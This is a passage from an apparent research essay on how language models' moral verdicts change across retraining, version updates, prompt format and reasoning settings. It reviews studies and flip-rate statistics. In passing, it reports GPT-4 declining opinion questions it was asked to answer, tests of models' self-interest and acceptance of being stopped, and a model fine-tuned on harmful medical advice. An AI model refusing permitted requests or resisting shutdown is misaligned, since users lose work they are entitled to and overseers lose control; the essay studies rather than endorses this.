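Close moral cases should flip most under retraining too, as they do under re-asking and rewording. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited their Reddit stories, the correlation between a model's earlier variation on a case and its flips after the edits ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so earlier variation helps predict flips but misses many fragile verdicts. Human disagreement also helps identify close cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models sorted texts into two categories and disagreed much more on texts that had also divided human readers. Neither result involves retraining, so both are only indirect evidence about seeds.

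Churn may also be lower between chatbot versions than in the image experiments. Those classifiers started from random weights, whereas two versions of a chatbot may share a pretrained model, and much of a model's behavior seems to come from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for five broad moral concerns that psychologists distinguish in people. It found that models already represent these concerns separately after pretraining, and that later training changes the representations selectively. However, two models could encode the same concerns and still weigh them differently in a verdict.

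Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined behavior more directly by measuring 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two different sets of instructions each, with three random seeds for every combination. The patterns of bias clustered more by pretrained model than by instructions. Changing the seed altered the strength of the biases modestly on average, although some went from near zero to much higher. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text was responsible. Each bias score averages over many scenarios, which could hide flips in individual answers.

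*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models' refusal rates on individual harmful requests. The rates correlated at 0.98 when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for later training, and at 0.81 when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. If moral verdicts behave like refusals, fine-tuning the same pretrained model again should flip few verdicts by chance, except in close cases. An update with a new pretraining run could flip many more, even if the pretraining text and the moral training were identical.

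Zhong and colleagues' BERT results fit this pattern less well. At the second-largest size, changing only the fine-tuning seed flipped 8.5% of answers, and changing the pretraining seed as well raised that only to 10.6%. The results are only loosely comparable, because refusal rates can stay highly correlated while close cases flip, and because each fine-tuning run gives BERT a new output layer with random initial weights. Still, it is too early to assume that a shared pretrained model keeps moral verdicts steady.

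### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured case-by-case moral churn across training seeds in a large model. The nearest figures are overall scores. In *C-VARC* (2025), which presents a collection of Chinese value rules for training models, three runs of one recipe on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 82.2%, 82.9% and 84.2% on a Chinese moral test. The lowest and highest scores are consistent with churn of between 2% and 34% between those two runs.

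Settling the matter would take several training runs of the old recipe and several of the new one, with different seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Every model would judge the same moral cases many times, in more than one wording. Some runs should also use a fresh sample of the human ratings.

The repeated answers let us separate the effect of the seed from that of sampling. Suppose that, on one case with two possible answers, the probability of answering "wrong" varies between runs of a recipe, with mean m and variance v. Two separate runs, each asked once, give different answers with probability 2m(1 − m). A single run asked twice gives different answers with an average probability of 2m(1 − m) − 2v. The difference, 2v, is the churn that the seed adds. For example, if half the runs answer "wrong" 80% of the time and the other half 40%, two separate runs give different answers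 48% of the time and a single run asked twice does so 40% of the time on average, so the seed adds 8 percentage points.

Researchers could find the cases that the new recipe really changed by adapting a check from Zhong and colleagues, who tested whether larger models were worse on some cases. They compared each case's average accuracy across all the small models with its average across all the large ones. They then repeated the comparison with two mixed groups, each containing half the small models and half the large ones, so any difference between these groups had to be chance. Large drops in accuracy were more common in the first comparison than in the second, and the excess gave a minimum for the share of cases that had truly got worse.

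When one model of each size was compared, the largest BERT did worse than the next size down on 4.5% of cases. With ten pretraining runs per size, Zhong and colleagues could confirm a real decline on at least 1.2% of cases, but with two runs they could confirm it on only 0.4%. A moral version of the experiment would therefore need many runs to detect a small change in values. *PolyPythias* (2025) already provides ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, but these models are all small by current standards and would need fine-tuning before they could answer moral questions sensibly.

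Few organizations could afford to pretrain a large model ten times, but repeating the fine-tuning ten times from one pretrained model would be easier. Those runs would leave out any churn from pretraining, but they are the right baseline for an update that keeps the same pretrained weights.

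## The same opinion questions put to a chatbot months apart

People outside the company that trained a chatbot cannot repeat its training, but they can ask its old and new versions the same questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because Chen and colleagues also measured how often GPT-3.5 gave conflicting answers, which few studies of commercial chatbots do.

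The 1,506 multiple-choice questions came from public opinion polls, for example on whether the United States will become more or less important in the world. Many are not moral questions. The model was prompted to pick the single best option, and the temperature was 0.1, which leaves little randomness in the answers.

### GPT-3.5 gave different opinions

Both versions of GPT-3.5 answered almost every question, and 27% of the answers changed between them. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. The average repeat disagreement is 4.9%, and subtracting it from the 27% churn, as in the formula for excess disagreement, leaves about 22 percentage points.

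The subtraction is valid only if the runs were independent and the repeats captured all the ordinary variation. If the two runs of a version were minutes apart, they may have missed some variation between servers or days. But ordinary variation would have to be more than five times as large as it was in the repeats to explain the whole 27%, so GPT-3.5's behavior changed by more than sampling noise. The excess on a single question cannot exceed 100 points, so an average excess of 22 points also means that the answer probabilities changed on at least 22% of the questions.

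It is harder to say how far the model's leanings moved, because a low temperature exaggerates small shifts. When the answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.1 means the program raises each option's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a new version's probability of choosing one of two options falls from 55% to 45% at the ordinary temperature of 1. At 0.1, the old version chooses that option 88% of the time and the new one 12%. The excess on that question is then 58 points, compared with 1 point at temperature 1. So the 22 points could come from complete reversals on about a fifth of the questions, or from modest shifts on a larger number of close ones.

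The random seed used in training could also be responsible. Chen and colleagues tested one March model and one June model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether retraining either model with a different seed would have produced the same opinions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, changing only the seed flipped up to 32% of RoBERTa's answers. RoBERTa is much smaller and older than GPT-3.5, so that figure is a poor guide to a chatbot, but it shows that 22 points is not too large a change for a seed to produce.

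Some of the changed answers may have little to do with opinions. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, but the June version called 98.7% of them all composite, and it had mostly stopped working through the steps. If GPT-3.5 had similarly begun to favor one answer on the opinion questions, such as the first option, many of its answers would have changed without any change of opinion. Testing for this would require reordering the options and rewording the questions, but Chen and colleagues report only one format.

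### GPT-4 stopped giving opinions

The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions, and the June version answered 22.1%. The March version predicted a decline when asked about America's future importance. The June version called the question subjective and said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

Chen and colleagues treat this as part of a wider decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, since the prompt asked for an answer. But OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid contested subjects, in which case it was following that training instead of the prompt. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions before the same update and 5% after it, a drop that Chen and colleagues suspect came from a stronger safety layer.

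The result depends heavily on whether refusals count as flips. If a refusal is one more possible answer, GPT-4's churn was at least 75.5%. If refusals are missing data, only the questions that both versions answered remain, which is between 297 and 333 of the 1,506, and the response rates are consistent with any amount of churn among those. These questions are also unlikely to be typical, because a model that avoids subjective questions will mostly answer the less subjective ones, where its answers were probably steadier to begin with.

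Researchers have not settled on one way to treat refusals and hedged answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) leaves refusals out of its measure of how much answers vary when nobody has changed anything. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), written for companies that build on other companies' models, counts new refusals of previously supported requests as behavioral drift. Kaplan counts hedged and conditional answers as misaligned in tests of self-interest and of whether a model accepts being stopped, so a model that only became more evasive would score as less aligned on those tests.

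A refusal doesn't count as a flip here because it isn't one of the fixed verdicts, and it doesn't show which verdict the model would give if pressed. It seems best to treat it as a change in which questions the model answers, and to report the refusal rate for each version alongside the flips. Such a change still isn't morally neutral. If a model's answer about a cruel act changes from "wrong" to "no opinion", people should look at the change even though no verdict has reversed.

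Refusals can also depend on settings unrelated to the moral question. Huang found that with reasoning off or at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate two veterinary dilemmas. It refused none in the same period when given a fixed reasoning budget.

### A month of daily judgments

Comparing two versions three months apart cannot show whether a change was gradual, sudden or lasted only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) repeated its questions much more often. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of recent US presidents twice a day through the ordinary chat interfaces. They scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on the long-term flourishing of the US population, so the scores reflect predictions as well as values. The chatbots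 also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

A change of sign, from beneficial to harmful or back, is the closest thing here to a flipped verdict. Between two runs on the same day, signs flipped in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different configurations gave opposite signs in 4.3% of cases on average, so Gemini's signs flipped between runs nearly as often as signs differed between configurations. These rates may understate the instability, because Vasilyev started a new chat whenever a chatbot refused to score or broke the format.

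Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. News is an unlikely cause, since most of the actions were years old. Vasilyev attributes the difference to the order of the list, which changed every day but stayed the same for both runs within a day. For every configuration except Mistral's, lengthening the gap from one day to 25 added another 0.06 to 0.14 points. Reshuffling the list seems to have changed scores about as much as waiting another 24 days. The design cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing, but anyone who uses same-day repeats as the baseline and then changes the order risks mistaking the effect of reshuffling for drift.

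Mistral's scores changed abruptly. On September 27, the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The prompts stayed the same. The visible signs of the move were a new name for incognito mode and, a day later, the removal of the separate "Think" option.

| Mistral's judgments of the 40 actions | Before September 27 | From September 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of score, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
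| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other configurations' average score | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Length of comment, in characters | 31 | 90 |

Confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it, and it stayed low to the end of the month. The change in behavior was lasting, but it was hardly a reversal of Mistral's views. The new system gave milder scores, was less sure of them and explained them at greater length. It may also have been a different model, since Mistral does not state which model runs the new service. Vasilyev used only one prompt for the actions, so nobody knows whether the scores would still be milder if the prompt were reworded.

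Other changes were temporary. On five days between September 15 and 21, Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. It normally scored no more than 2.5% of actions at zero, but on those days the share rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. A user who asked on September 16 and again in October would have concluded that Opus had become more decisive. If the user had first asked on September 17, a normal day, they would probably have noticed no change. Vasilyev picked out the five days by looking at the data, which usually exaggerates a pattern, but all days before the release still differed significantly from all days after it on 11 of 12 measures.

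Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 5. On six days it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, but its scores for the presidents' actions barely changed. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

### Changes under an unchanged name

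Developers who connect to a model directly can usually request a particular version by name, which should prevent some of these surprises. But some names point to whichever version the company currently prefers. Kirgis and colleagues, whose work Kaplan summarizes, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

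Huang's repeated moral dilemmas are more reassuring about two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its verdicts over four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same over two weeks. GPT-5.6-Luna changed about one in seven within three to 14 days. These rates cover only the prompts where both answers gave a readable verdict, 74% to 81% of the total, so a switch from a verdict to a refusal is not counted as a change.

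Luna's changed answers look more like sampling noise than an unannounced update. Agreement was 85.7% after about two weeks and 82.5% after about three days, whereas drift should have made it lower after the longer gap. The three-day figure rests on only 126 prompts, so the difference between the two means little, but there is no sign of disagreement building up over time.

The clearest change in Huang's data involved another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. With reasoning switched off, the printed order of the options affected Sonnet 4.6's answers about half as much in August 2026 as in June (−0.091, compared with −0.176). A related measure, which compares questions about approving with questions about opposing, stayed at −0.273. Over the same period, the model began refusing to answer the two veterinary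 dilemmas. The halving is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found drops of 41% to 48%.

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the model was not retrained, and the change came from the software around it. The company says its request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and describes the resulting differences as minor. A weaker order effect could still flip close verdicts in a test that always lists the options in the same order. Those flips would come from the format of the question, not from a change in the model's moral leanings. A single overall score might miss the change, since one measure halved while the other did not move.

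Another possible case comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), in which GPT-4o evaluated the behavior of AI agents. The link between its evaluations and the agents' preferences was strong in eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in eight identical runs in June, under a model name that included a date. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but the eight zeros could also mean that the format of the answers changed and the measurement stopped working.

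### What a user can find out without the weights

Some companies let users see the probabilities of the tokens a model might write, which makes changes to the model cheap to detect. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers requested one token every hour from 189 connections to models at ten providers, for more than four months. They found signs that undisclosed changes were pervasive, even for models with public weights. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that uses test questions. Users can rerun the moral test when the token probabilities shift, though a shift alone doesn't show that any moral verdict has changed.

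If the company still offers the old version, the user can question both versions on the same days, with the cases in the same order. Day-to-day changes in the service are then less likely to be mistaken for differences between versions. If the old version is gone, the user needs answers recorded on several days before the update, because a single day may have fallen during an episode like the one with Opus 5.

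If the new verdicts persist for weeks, in several wordings and with the options reordered, the user can fairly say that the service now judges these cases differently. A moderator or adviser who relies on the verdicts may not need to know more. But the user cannot tell from the answers alone whether the company changed the weights, the hidden instructions or a safety filter, or whether a random seed caused the change.

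Steady answers are also weak evidence that a model's values are unchanged if they come from only one setting. For example, the model that Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice changed mostly when reasoning was off, so a user who tested it only with reasoning on would have missed most of the change.

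## Self-driving car dilemmas: a preference that reversed between two versions

Opinion polls mix moral questions with predictions about the world, but self-driving car dilemmas are only about whom the car should spare. Two versions of one model gave nearly opposite results on these dilemmas.

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each one, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the participant chooses who dies. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the dilemmas as text. In one, the car can drive on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light (Case 1), or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside the car (Case 2). The model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto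 discards answers that do not clearly pick one. A program generates thousands of these dilemmas by varying nine features, such as the characters' ages, whether they are people or pets, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the signal.

In 2024 Takemoto and Muhammad Ahmad used this method on 52 models, giving each one 5,000 to 50,000 dilemmas. The models are all old now, but they included successive versions of the same model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers over pedestrians in version 001 (a score of about −0.7) and pedestrians over passengers in version 002 (about +0.7).

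### How many verdicts must have flipped

The score is called the average marginal component effect. It measures how much more often a model spares one kind of character than another, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas. For passengers and pedestrians it is

effect = share of dilemmas in which the model spares the pedestrians − share in which it spares the passengers

Each verdict spares exactly one of the two groups, so the shares add up to 100%. An effect of −0.7 means that version 001 spared the pedestrians about 15% of the time (0.15 − 0.85), and +0.7 means that version 002 spared them about 85% of the time. If both versions answered the same dilemmas and few answers were unusable, at least 70% of the verdicts flipped. The share that flipped could have been as high as 100%, if version 002 did not spare the pedestrians in the few cases where version 001 had.

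The averages also rule out sampling noise as the explanation, even without repeated questions. Excess disagreement on one dilemma is (p − q)², where p and q are the two versions' probabilities of sparing the pedestrians. The average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an average shift of 0.7 implies an average excess of at least 0.7² = 0.49, or 49 percentage points, more than twice the 22 points for GPT-3.5's opinions. As with GPT-3.5, the random seed used in training could still explain the shift.

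OpenAI's models changed less. GPT-3.5's preference for sparing people who obey the law faded from version to version, while GPT-4's averages stayed about the same. As with accuracy scores, many individual verdicts can flip while the average stays stable. Suppose two versions both have an effect of +0.4 for obeying the law, so each spares the law-abiding group in 70% of the dilemmas and the lawbreakers in 30%. The two versions could agree on every dilemma, or they could disagree on as many as 60% if they never spare the lawbreakers in the same dilemma.

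### Other comparisons between generations

Researchers have compared many more models since then, mostly by their averages. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models from six companies to rate 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one scene, a student copies a classmate's answers, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. At almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the average ratings of a representative sample of Americans. They rated disloyalty and disobedience as less wrong than the Americans did, and harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more wrong.

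In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) found the opposite trend with self-driving cars. Across 75 model configurations, a tenfold increase in size brought a model's nine effects about 21% closer to the human ones, and extended reasoning brought them about 16% closer still. A later release date made no detectable difference once size was taken into account, though 95% of the models came from a two-year period.

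Both results can be right, since a model may agree more with people about whom a car should spare and less about loyalty to an employer. The studies also use different human standards, one American and one global. It therefore makes little sense to say that newer models are drifting toward or away from human values in general. Neither study counts reversed verdicts on individual cases, and both compare models that differ in size and design as well as age.

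*The Moving Target*, an audit of open models, comes closer to comparing updates. It follows four model families through three generations each, with three prompt templates for every test. Scores changed between neighboring generations by much more than they would have if nothing had changed. However, the tests concern trustworthiness, not moral dilemmas. The title of Naser's 2026 article in *Technology in Society*, which Kaplan cites, uses "moral value drift" for change across generations: *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*. That kind of drift is easier to establish than moral drift as defined here, which has to persist through rewording and retraining.

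### Could the order of the options explain the reversal?

Some models tend to pick the first or last option regardless of its content. Whether this tendency can reverse a measured preference depends on how the test orders the options.

Suppose a model picks Case 1 without regard to content in a share b of the dilemmas and follows its moral preference in the rest. Let e be the effect that the preference alone would produce. If Case 1 spares the pedestrians in half of the dilemmas and the passengers in the other half, the habit helps each group equally, and the measured effect is

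(1 − b) × e

The habit shrinks the effect but can't change its sign. If Case 1 always spares the passengers, every thoughtless choice of Case 1 counts as a vote for them, and the measured effect is

(1 − b) × e − b

If Case 1 always spares the pedestrians, b is added instead. Here is what happens to a model with a real effect of +0.4, a moderate preference for pedestrians, that picks Case 1 automatically 60% of the time:

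| Arrangement of the options | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Each group is spared by Case 1 half the time | +0.16 |
| Case 1 always spares the passengers | −0.44 |
| Case 1 always spares the pedestrians | +0.76 |

The original Moral Machine test for language models did not evenly balance characters between the two cases in its dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran its program and counted where each kind of character appeared. Of 50,000 dilemmas, 24,831 set passengers against pedestrians, and all of these put the passengers in the same case and the pedestrians in the other. Six other features, including age and sex, were split about three to one between the cases, and only obedience to the law was split evenly.

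A model with no preference between passengers and pedestrians could therefore have produced Gemini's results. If version 001 picked one case 85% of the time and version 002 picked the other equally often, the effects would be −0.7 and +0.7. The 52-model test may not have used the unbalanced program, but it followed the same method, and Takemoto's 2026 paper still refers to the original for how it generates dilemmas.

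The effects of the other features can help test whether a position habit explains the reversal. If the options lean three to one and the model had no strong preferences about age, sex and the four others, the same switch of habit would move their effects from about 0.35 on one side of zero to about 0.35 on the other. If those effects did not change while the passenger effect reversed, a position habit would be an unlikely explanation. The surest check is to present each dilemma again with the options swapped.

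GPT-3.5's preference for the law-abiding may have faded without any change in its attitude to lawbreakers. The test puts law-abiding people in each of the two cases equally often, so a growing habit of picking one case would shrink the measured preference. Position habits might also explain part of Takemoto's finding that larger models depart less from the human averages, if they have weaker habits.

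Oh and Demberg found very strong habits in some small models. One version of OLMo, an open research model, picked Case 2 in 99% of balanced dilemmas. GPT-4 was less extreme, with 33% for Case 1 and 59% for Case 2 (the rest were unusable). When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, the preferences of the larger models differed on many features from those in the original study. They also counted how many verdicts changed when they altered the prompt but not the dilemma:

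| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53.2% | 19.8% |
| The two labels exchanged | 65.0% | 36.7% |
| The two descriptions exchanged | 51.7% | 19.3% |
| A double bar between the instructions and the dilemma | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| The final instruction phrased as a question | 69.0% | 11.3% |

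The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so they could answer the same question differently when asked again. The table does not subtract this disagreement, so the lowest flip rates may be partly chance. Chance alone cannot explain the highest rates, because two answers picked by coin toss would differ only half the time. Llama 2's 65% flip rate means that exchanging the labels pushed it toward the opposite verdict.

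### Separating stance from the form of the answer

Swapping the options removes the effect of position from the average, but the size of that effect is also useful to know. Huang's study of yes-or-no answers measures it separately, along with two other tendencies, using 1.35 million answers to 20 published dilemmas on topics such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save several.

The method rests on pairs of questions that pose the same choice but differ in one respect, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

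stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. A model that answers "no" to both questions 90% of the time has p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −0.8.

That bias could come from the word "no" or from its position. Huang measures it twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first. Changing the order reverses the sign of a position preference but leaves a word preference unchanged, so half the sum of the two measurements is the word's effect and half the difference is the position's effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the bias of −0.91 with "yes" first splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. These figures imply a bias of −0.49 with "no" first.

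Neither check rules out a third habit, which is that some models tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, whether that is approving or opposing. To detect this, Huang replaces "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varies which label stands for which verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary comparison, at −0.08, but its bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest of any model. The bias persisted with other labels, such as numbers and plus and minus signs.

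All 23 configurations of the ten models had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and newer models were not reliably better. The biases also change between models in the same line, which matters when comparing versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall bias was −0.91, while Sonnet 5's was +0.07 in one configuration and +0.12 in another. Suppose both models are evenly torn on a dilemma and their average biases apply to it. If each were asked only whether it approves, with "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5 would say "yes" about 5% of the time and Sonnet 5 at least 53%. A test with that single question would record a large moral change even though the stance had not changed.

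Huang also measured stance in two ways that didn't rely on yes-or-no answers. In the first, the models rated how acceptable each of the two actions was, on several scales and in several wordings. In the second, they stated a decision in their own words, and another model recorded which action they had chosen. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the recorded decisions closely followed the ratings (median correlation 0.87). Free answers were much harder to sort in the study of Reddit conflicts, probably because the sorter had to choose among five kinds of blame instead of two actions.

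### Wording, viewpoint and instructions

In the Reddit conflicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited, changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, while trivial edits flipped 7.5%. Retelling the story in the third person ("the main person dated their partner for around seven months") flipped 27.3%, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's slang flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of the conflicts, the verdicts stayed the same under trivial edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed, so a test that used only trivial edits would have counted them as stable.

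Across all the edits to the stories, 58% of the flips mattered to the person asking because they changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The rest changed only whether the blame was shared.

A study by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggests that a new answer format can change about as many verdicts as switching to another company's model. It compared three ways of asking for a fixed verdict: verdict first, explanation first, and with the instructions moved to the system prompt (the hidden text that sets up a chatbot before the user writes). On average, a model gave the same verdict in two of these formats 67.6% of the time. Two different models answering in the same format agreed 70.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the format test used a sample with more close cases.

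Moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how many flips to expect from another. If a company updates the model in its product and rearranges the prompt at the same time, the prompt change may flip more verdicts than the model change.

The answer format can also push verdicts in one direction. When the models gave their verdict first, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they replied freely, they did so in 9.2%, and in another 21% they blamed no one in particular and mostly gave advice. An observer who compared last year's verdict-first answers with this year's free replies could easily conclude that the models had become more lenient.

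Newer models share these weaknesses in ordinary conversations. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks four leading models for advice on a dilemma and offers one argument for an action and one against. Reversing the order of the arguments changed the judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the arguments in separate messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. Adding remarks about the weather made little difference. The researchers set the temperature to zero to reduce noise, but they used one sampling seed per model, so their figures may include some flips that repeating the same prompt would also have produced.

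### Switching reasoning on

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or companies can switch this on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with this reasoning on and off, three times each, and compared the majority verdicts. Each model's weights were the same in both modes.

| Model | Flipped verdicts | Average reasoning per answer, in tokens |
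|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

Claude's 1% is weak evidence of how reasoning affects its verdicts, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so its figure reflects the difference between very little reasoning and a little more. Within a single mode, the three answers to the same scenario differed in zero to seven of the 100 scenarios. Taking the majority answer removes some of that noise, so the 8% and 9% probably include real effects of reasoning, but one flip in 100 could easily be chance.

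Reasoning models also changed their verdicts with the format of the question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four of these models on their sample of conflicts, 19.4% of the verdicts still flipped. In the models whose reasoning they could read, double-checking was most common on the conflicts where verdicts were least stable. Double-checking may be more a sign that a case is hard than a way to make the verdict stable.

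Comparing an old version without reasoning to a new one with it therefore mixes the effect of the new version with the effect of reasoning. Reasoning can also hide a change in values, as it did in Kaplan's model trained on harmful medical advice.

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

A fair comparison uses the same cases, system prompt, temperature, list of permitted answers and rules for handling refusals for both versions. Reasoning should be on for both or off for both, and its length should be reported because the same setting can produce very different amounts. If the company changes the default setting with an update, it helps to test the new version at the old setting to see the effect of the new weights, and again at the new default to see the change users will notice.

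Other features should vary, but in the same way for both versions. Each option should appear first and last equally often, and each label should stand for each verdict equally often. Questions about approval should be matched with questions about opposition. The cases should appear in several wordings and from more than one viewpoint. A new viewpoint can alter the moral facts a little, for example by making someone's intentions less clear, so some changes in verdict may be reasonable.

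Researchers can vary the format without asking more questions. With a budget of 10,000 questions, they can ask 5,000 self-driving car dilemmas twice, swapping the options the second time. If a version spares the same group both times, its choice followed the content, whereas if it picks the same case number both times, its choice followed the position or the label. Applying this test to the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash would show directly whether the preference for passengers had reversed or only the preference for a case number.

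## Asking each question ten times before and after an update

Asking a model about a dilemma twice, with the options swapped the second time, can show whether it tends to choose an option because of its position. But two answers are too few to estimate how often a version would call an act "wrong". To find out which answers an update changed, researchers can ask both versions each question many times and compare how often each gives that verdict.

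In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each question ten times before and after a model update and compared the answers using the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology. Therapists use the index to check whether a patient's score changed by more than the test's ordinary error after treatment. The index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991, divides the change by that error. Cacioli treated each test question as a patient and the model update as the treatment.

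The questions were 2,000 multiple-choice items on physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten options each. Cacioli asked each one ten times at a temperature of 0.7, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models. A question's score is the share of its ten answers that were correct. The index is then

error of one version = s × √(1 − r)

pooled error = √(old version's error² + new version's error²)

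index = (new score − old score) ÷ pooled error

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores across questions, and r is their reliability. Cacioli estimated r by repeatedly splitting the ten answers to each question into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a value that extreme 5% of the time.

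| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Pooled error | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| All reliable changes | 21.3% | 28.0% |

So the gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse at law.

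### Two problems with the counts

Cacioli also reports results that exclude questions both versions always got right or both always got wrong, since these gave no sign of change. That leaves 952 questions for Llama and 652 for Qwen. For Llama, the paper gives two incompatible totals. It reports 321 reliable gains and 270 reliable losses, which together are 62.1% of the 952, but its table puts the churn at 44.7%, or 426 questions.

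Llama's 21.3% in the table above is based on the lower count. The higher count would raise it to 29.6%, above Qwen's 28.0%, although Cacioli describes Llama's update as the minor one. The stated rule fits the higher count better. With a pooled error of 0.085, any shift above 0.167 counts as reliable, and the paper reports that 56.4% of the 952 questions shifted by at least 0.2. The lower count would make sense if Cacioli had used a slightly larger error to calculate it, so that a shift of two answers in ten fell just below the cutoff.

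The other problem is that chance could have produced Qwen's 254 losses, as Cacioli concludes. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recorded how many gains and losses each shuffle produced. Qwen's gains (306, against a cutoff of 299) exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, as did Llama's gains and losses, but Qwen's losses did not.

But the cutoffs, 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are almost exactly what one would get by tossing a coin to decide the direction of each change, with 426 changes for Llama and 560 for Qwen. The shuffle therefore seems to have swapped all ten old answers to a question with all ten new ones, which reverses a change without altering its size. Such a check can show that gains outnumber losses, but not that there are more changes than chance would produce. Gains and losses cannot both pass it, since they cannot both make up more than half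 of the changes. Llama's gains and losses both passed only because the paper compared counts based on 591 changes with cutoffs based on 426.

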